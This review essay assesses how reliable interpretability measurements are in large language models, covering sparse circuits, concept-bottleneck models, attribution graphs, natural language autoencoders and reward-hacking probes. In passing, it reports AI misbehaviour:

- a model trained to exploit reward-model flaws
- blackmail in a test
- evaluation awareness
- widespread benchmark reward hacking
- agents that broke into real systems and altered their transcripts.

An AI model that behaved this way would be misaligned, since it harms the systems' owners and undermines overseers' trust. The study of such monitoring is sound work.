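Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated OpenAI's work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and results on the third were mixed. Drori counted nodes, so the advantage does not come only from OpenAI's choice to count edges.

However, the search could also find circuits for behaviour the model didn't have. Drori made up a task in which the model had to predict "is" after a male name and an action, and "when" after a female name and an action. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. By removing the right nodes, the search can apparently build a new mechanism out of the model's parts.

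Drori also tested repeatability by running the search 100 times on one model with different random seeds. The task was to choose the pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence. In the search prompts, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss, many gave almost no probability to the right answer when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those same-gender prompts right, so these circuits did not describe how it worked.

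These results are evidence against the search method rather than against sparse training. Drori also set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average value, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI's sparse models on two coding tasks and found that the models still used different circuits when the same task was worded with a different template. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, which could mean that the models were merging them into one general method. But the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks also grew, by a similar amount to the overlap between templates for the quotation-mark task. The extra overlap may therefore come from tasks sharing neurons.

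If most neurons in ordinary models already have one main function, as Cammarata argues, sparse training would help mainly by giving each neuron fewer connections to trace. That benefit depends on a search method that finds the connections the model uses.

### Predicting through named concepts

Guide Labs released an 8-billion-parameter model and, in *Steerling-8B* (2026), described it as the first that can trace any token it generates to its input, to human-understandable concepts and to its training data. The company offers the model through its own product, so it has a commercial interest in the claim.

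The technical report *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built the concept list. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages. The team clustered the tags, had a language model name the clusters, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 labels, nearly all for topics. A smaller model then labelled each passage of the training text.

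The quality of the concepts varies. For a sample of 100 concepts, people saw only the words most strongly associated with each one and judged whether those words formed a recognisable idea. They said yes in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the language model's names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50.

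The *concept module* sits between the transformer's last layer and its output. It splits the final activation into three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The known part $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts. The discovered part $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum over about 100,000 further concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, the score for any next token is exactly the sum of three contributions, which are the dot products of each part with the token's output direction. An ordinary dictionary approximates the activations of an already trained model, whereas the concept module is part of the model and its contributions add up exactly. The sum is exact even if the concepts explain very little, because the residual makes up any difference.

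### Four properties and two scaling laws

Madsen and colleagues measured four properties:

- *Concept loss* is the error in predicting which labelled concepts appear in a passage.
- *Independence loss* measures how much the known and discovered parts vary together.
- *Concept contribution* is the share of the output score that comes from the known and discovered parts rather than the residual.
- *Concept alignment* is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words a concept promotes match its name.

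During pretraining, separate losses directly encourage the first three properties but not the fourth.

The team trained models across a thousandfold range of compute. Some were autoregressive, writing text from left to right, and others were diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fill in masked tokens. All four properties improved with compute in both kinds. The team then fitted a law that separates the number of parameters *P* from the number of training tokens *D*:

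$$m(P,D) = e \pm \big(A_P P^{-\alpha} + A_D D^{-\beta}\big)$$

Here *m* is the property, *e* is the value it approaches with unlimited scale, and the sign depends on whether lower or higher is better. This law explained 62–94% of the variance between models, compared with 49–75% for a law based on compute alone.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with more parameters, alignment improved mainly with more data, and contribution depended on both. It suggests that a larger model may have more room for the concepts, while more data may clarify what each one means.

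If larger models improve because they have more room, part of the improvement may come from keeping the concept list the same length at every size. With a 10-million-parameter transformer, the concept module made up about 89% of the whole model, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B. Larger models probably represent more concepts, so giving them a longer list would test whether the benefit lasts.

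### How well did the laws predict the 8B model?

The table compares forecasts from the smaller diffusion models with the results for Steerling-8B.

| Property | Better | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
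| Concept alignment | Higher | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Guide Labs says that three properties landed close to their forecasts and that independence loss was better than predicted. That is true for the law based on compute. Under the law that fits the small models better, independence loss was about two and a half times as high as predicted. The technical report lists both forecasts but highlights only the favourable one.

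The training run also departed from the laws. Independence loss stayed low for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the final third, which had not happened in the team's small trial runs. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to heavier masking of the input and to the gradual replacement of correct concept labels with the model's own predictions. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell, although under the law it should rise with more data.

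The measured values were taken after another 150 billion tokens of training with a modified method. The team added a second independence penalty and discouraged use of the residual more strongly. It also trained concepts to promote their characteristic words, which is close to what the alignment score measures. Before these changes, independence loss was 1.907, contribution was 0.851 and alignment was 3.730. The large model was therefore trained partly differently from the small models used for the forecasts. Tuning Steerling-8B to follow instructions then raised independence loss to 2.863, while contribution and alignment improved slightly.

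### What the scores say about understanding

Concept contribution can be high even when the labelled concepts add little to a token's score, because it also counts the discovered concepts. For example, if the labelled concepts add 1, the discovered concepts add 6 and the residual adds 1, concept contribution is 7/8, although the labelled concepts supply only 1/8 of the score.

Without a baseline for comparison, the concept loss of 0.002 also doesn't show how well Steerling-8B detects concepts. Each passage has only a few of the 33,732 labels, so almost any model that confidently predicts "absent" will have a tiny average error. In a test of the labelling model, passages received about eight labels each. If the training passages are similar, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0023.

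Independence loss is hard to compare between models because it depends on the size of the activations as well as on how strongly the known and discovered parts are correlated. Doubling both parts multiplies the loss by 16 but leaves their correlation unchanged.

A forum comment on the *Steerling-8B* release objects more broadly that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. This objection applies only partly, because the architecture makes the concepts contribute to every output score. But a concept named "sports" could also carry information about gender, and the contributions would still add up to the score. These contributions also describe only the final step, so they don't explain how earlier layers determine which concepts activate.

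Steering is a more direct test because it checks whether adding a concept's direction to earlier layers changes the text. In the pretrained model, steering raised the average score for how strongly the concept appeared from 0.03 to 1.07 out of 2, but made the text less fluent. About a third of the less frequent concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. The later stage of training, which included training the model to respond to steering, raised the average score to 1.25. Most of that gain probably came from the rest of the stage, because in a shorter trial the score reached 1.21 without the steering training and 1.24 with it.

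Even if all four properties improve reliably with size, the result would not carry over to ordinary models. Guide Labs acknowledges that the metrics test "the specific interface that the architecture was trained to provide". Ordinary models have no such interface, so other developers would have to train their models this way from the start. Doing so seems to sacrifice far less performance for a given amount of compute than making models weight-sparse. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2–67.3% for six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute.

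A fixed list of concepts could make measurements more repeatable, because each labelled concept keeps its name in every training run and researchers can match it across runs without comparing directions. The discovered concepts don't have this advantage. Researchers could test repeatability by training the same model from several seeds and checking whether the resulting models attribute the same outputs to the same concepts. Madsen and colleagues do not report such a test, and no outside group appears to have tested their scaling law.

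## How reliable are measurements inside frontier models?

Developers now use internal measurements to audit models far larger than most models tested in reliability studies. For each kind of measurement, the table lists the largest model on which researchers repeated it to see how much the result changed.

| Measurement | Largest model | What the researchers repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Pythia-2.8B | The search, on four samples of prompts |
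| Dictionary latents | Llama 3 8B | Training, with two seeds |
| Explanation scores | Apertus-8B | Scoring, with different texts, explainers and wordings |
| Probe accuracy | Qwen2.5-72B | Training, with three seeds |
| Probe readings on agents | Kimi K3 | The added question, in three wordings |

Only the last row covers a frontier-scale model, and the study in that row varies only the wording of one question. Cammarata's neuron audits also covered Kimi K3, but they were informal. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its Claude models, so outsiders can't place them on a curve fitted to smaller models.

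### Why trends in smaller models may not continue

A model with a trillion parameters is about 14 times the size of the largest one in Wu and Wei's probe study. Their law, which predicts probe error from parameter count, extrapolated fairly well to models 14 times larger, but each test stayed within one family of dense base models. Many frontier models are mixtures of experts, for which the law gives different predictions depending on whether total or active parameters are counted. For a trillion-parameter model with 50 billion parameters active on each token, the law for truth probes on Qwen2.5 predicts an error of 0.033 from the total count and 0.063 from the active count.

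Developers also train frontier models extensively after pretraining, which can change what there is to measure. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for harmful requests in general, which draw on many features for particular kinds of harm. They think fine-tuning built the general features out of concepts from pretraining. In a version of the model with a hidden goal, features related to that goal were active in every conversation with the assistant, even when the goal was irrelevant. A trend fitted to base models is weak evidence about how well an instrument can find representations that only later training creates. Later training doesn't necessarily make models harder to read, though, since Wu and Wei's truth probes did better on the assistant versions of Qwen2.5 than on the base versions.

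Auditors also care about behaviour that small models rarely show. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as saying that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought. A method that works well on one token of a short prompt may still miss something that develops over a long transcript.

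### Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku

An *attribution graph* shows how features influence one another and the output as a model responds to one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method on an 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing*. Lindsey and colleagues then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

The researchers replace the model's MLPs with a transcoder that has 30 million features across all layers. For each prompt, they add error terms to correct for the differences between the transcoder and the original model, and copy the original's attention patterns. They then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output, remove weak contributions, and group related features by hand.

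One prompt required the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the two-step path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead, and the model output "Sacramento".

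These interventions are necessary because the graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. But some agreement between a graph and an intervention is uninformative. Lindsey and colleagues held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer had to match the graph. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

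The researchers roughly estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure measures how often the method was useful rather than how often it was right. The published examples were selected from the successes, and even these cover only a small part of the model's computation. In the study of how the model plans rhymes, for example, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems. In the other poems, the model may not have planned its rhymes, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

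Because of these gaps, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. If a model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous mechanism, and the method would find such a mechanism a quarter of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance only to 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise conclude that failing to find problems could support only a very modest update in a safety case.

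Attribution graphs also can't explain why a model attends to one token rather than another, because they take the attention patterns as given. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined attention in the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 129 questions with two possible answers. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent came first. They traced the drop to features for harm and refusal that together reduced attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This is good evidence that the feature affects the behaviour, though the researchers present the work as preliminary.

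### Descriptions in ordinary language

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in sentences instead of a list of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. An NLA has two parts, both built from copies of the subject model. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

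$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - R(V(\mathbf{x}))\rVert^2$$

where *V*(**x**) is the description and *R* turns it back into an activation.

This loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first train both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. After this training, the NLA typically explains 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help the reconstructor, which raises the figure to 60–80%.

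A verbaliser could in principle learn to hide information in its choice of words. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

They also ran five tests in which they knew some of what the activation should contain. Scores improved during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although some gains were small, such as the Opus NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

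The Opus NLA explained less variance than the other two but did best on four of the five tests. This isn't good evidence that larger models are easier to read. The researchers chose each NLA's training budget and settings separately, and warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison across scale. The verbaliser is also a copy of the subject model, so a more capable subject also has a more capable verbaliser. Even with equal training budgets, this design would not separate how readable the subject is from how capable the verbaliser is.

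### False details and missed signals

NLAs often *confabulate*, meaning their descriptions include false claims. For one text about Korean historical records, the Opus NLA's description included a source that the text did not mention, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

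The reconstructor can help identify false claims, but only weakly. On average, deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but individual cases varied a lot. All these checks concern claims about the text, which researchers can read for themselves. They don't establish how often an NLA is wrong about a model's unspoken reasoning, and learning about that reasoning is the main reason to use an NLA.

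To study unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They flagged a larger share of responses in evaluations than in ordinary use. A blog summary by the company Noqta gives rates of about 16% for tests of destructive coding, 26% for a coding benchmark and under 1% for ordinary Claude.ai conversations. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the rate in the expected direction, and making prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged.

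These results support using the measurement to compare conditions, but the rates depend heavily on the 50-token rule. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of responses would be flagged by mistake. The actual false-alarm rate seems much lower, since only two of 50 internal coding transcripts were flagged, both conversations about designing evaluations. But that result is consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above the researchers' 5% threshold is weak evidence of awareness.

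The NLA also missed cases where the model openly mentioned being evaluated. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the model did so in more responses than the NLA flagged. The 50 sampled tokens often didn't include any from the relevant passage, but the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to that passage didn't mention a test either.

### Checking the descriptions by other means

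The strongest confirmation of an NLA reading came from training data, which researchers could check without reading the model's activations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and later found some with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

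In another case, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the original problem.

Researchers can also test whether editing a description changes the model's behaviour. They pass the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and add the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and making related changes altered a poem's rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the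 description led to more odd numbers than steering with a random vector did.

That random vector is a useful control because any large enough change to an activation might disrupt the original behaviour. But the behaviour depended on the exact prompt and even on small numerical differences in how the model ran, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### A model with a planted motive

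Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's motives, so when an NLA doesn't reveal a motive, it may have missed one or there may have been none to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested NLAs on a model with a known motive, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in *reward models*, the systems that score answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate.

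AI agents questioned the model to find out why it behaved oddly. According to Noqta, agents with an NLA found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, against less than 3% for other methods. SAEs did not reliably help, because they had latents for individual quirks but not for the idea that linked them.

The result also depended on the layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, which the researchers chose because earlier work had found a relevant feature there. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used for the five tests on ordinary Claude models, mentioned individual quirks but never reward models. An auditor who didn't know about the earlier finding could easily have chosen the wrong layer and concluded that the model had no such motive.

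### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut, such as copying a remembered solution or exploiting a fault in the tests. It is easier to check because much of it is visible in the model's behavior. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) examined Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts.

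Goodfire's researchers took simple synthetic code examples and used the difference between average activations to find a direction associated with cheating. The internet passages that activated this direction most strongly included one about computer makers who design machines to do well on a speed test rather than to be fast, and another about an image-translation system that hid information it would need later. Neither resembles the synthetic code, so the direction seems to represent something broader than a coding pattern. However, the passages that activate a direction most strongly can give too favourable an impression of it, as they did for neurons and latents.

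Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch reward hacking missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning. Investigators can confirm many of these detections from the model's visible behaviour. If an agent copies a published solution word for word, for example, they can find the original. Detections are harder to check this way when the attempt looks honest, because the probe could have raised a false alarm or found a hidden shortcut.

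The usefulness of such a probe depends on both its accuracy and how common reward hacking is. Suppose a probe catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. If half of all attempts involve reward hacking, 89% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% do, the share falls to 7%. A probe that works well on these benchmarks could therefore produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

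Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them down into understandable parts. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues some basic research.

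One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a less complete record of what models compute. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is the need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

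Henry describes an investigation conducted without internal measurements. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The evaluation organisation METR found that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

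These developments make internal measurements more valuable, but they are not evidence that the measurements have become more accurate. According to Lindsey, the team's urgent tasks include improving and evaluating monitors that read activations. The change of priorities is also not evidence that reliability falls with scale, because the reasons above concern the growing need for interpretability, and a team could shift towards practical work whether its instruments were getting better or worse.

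Google DeepMind made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving practical problems directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

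### What a trustworthy measurement would report

Studies of smaller models suggest five checks that would make measurements inside frontier models easier to trust. Published work on frontier models includes parts of each check.

| Check | Problem it can reveal | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated seeds and samples | The result depends on one training run or one set of texts | NLA steering repeated with new descriptions |
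| Random-model and random-label controls | The score doesn't depend on what the model has learned | A random steering vector, which covers only part of this check |
| Held-out domains | The instrument detects format or topic | Goodfire's probes, applied beyond their training data |
| Agreement between instruments | The result comes from one method's errors | NLA readings compared with attribution graphs and SAE features |
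| Planted properties | The instrument misses things or invents them | Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive |

The biggest gap in the evidence on NLAs is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared layers and training checkpoints, but not NLAs trained from different seeds. The compute required is a serious obstacle. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning stage took 16 GPUs a day and a half, or 576 GPU-hours, so five seeds would take 2,880. Generating descriptions repeatedly with the same trained NLA takes much less compute, but it doesn't measure differences between training runs.

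Other arbitrary choices can also affect measurements. When the researchers trained verbalisers to answer specific questions about activations, rewording the question changed scores by up to 10%. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a similar problem with Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at intermediate layers. The lens averages measurements from many token positions, and some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. A new version that mostly discards these positions more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

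A random-model control is harder to design for an NLA than for an SAE, because a verbaliser copied from a random network could not write coherent text. Researchers could instead train a normal verbaliser to describe a random network's activations. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that those activations still carry information about the input tokens, so the verbaliser might guess a plausible theme from them. If its descriptions scored nearly as well as descriptions of a trained model's activations, the test would mostly measure the verbaliser's knowledge of language.

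Agreement between instruments is most convincing when they are unlikely to fail in the same way. An NLA and an SAE trained on the same layer can both fail to detect information that the layer doesn't contain, as happened at the later layer of the model with the planted motive. Training records and changes in behaviour are better checks because they don't depend on reading the same activations.

Researchers know the right answer when they plant a property, but planted properties may be easier to find than motives that arise naturally. The altered Haiku was trained on documents that explicitly described its supposed biases, which gave the NLA a ready-made concept to name. A harder test would plant the behaviour without ever describing it, and would hide from the auditors both the motive and the layer where it is easiest to find. It would also include unaltered models to measure how often auditors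 report a motive that nobody planted.
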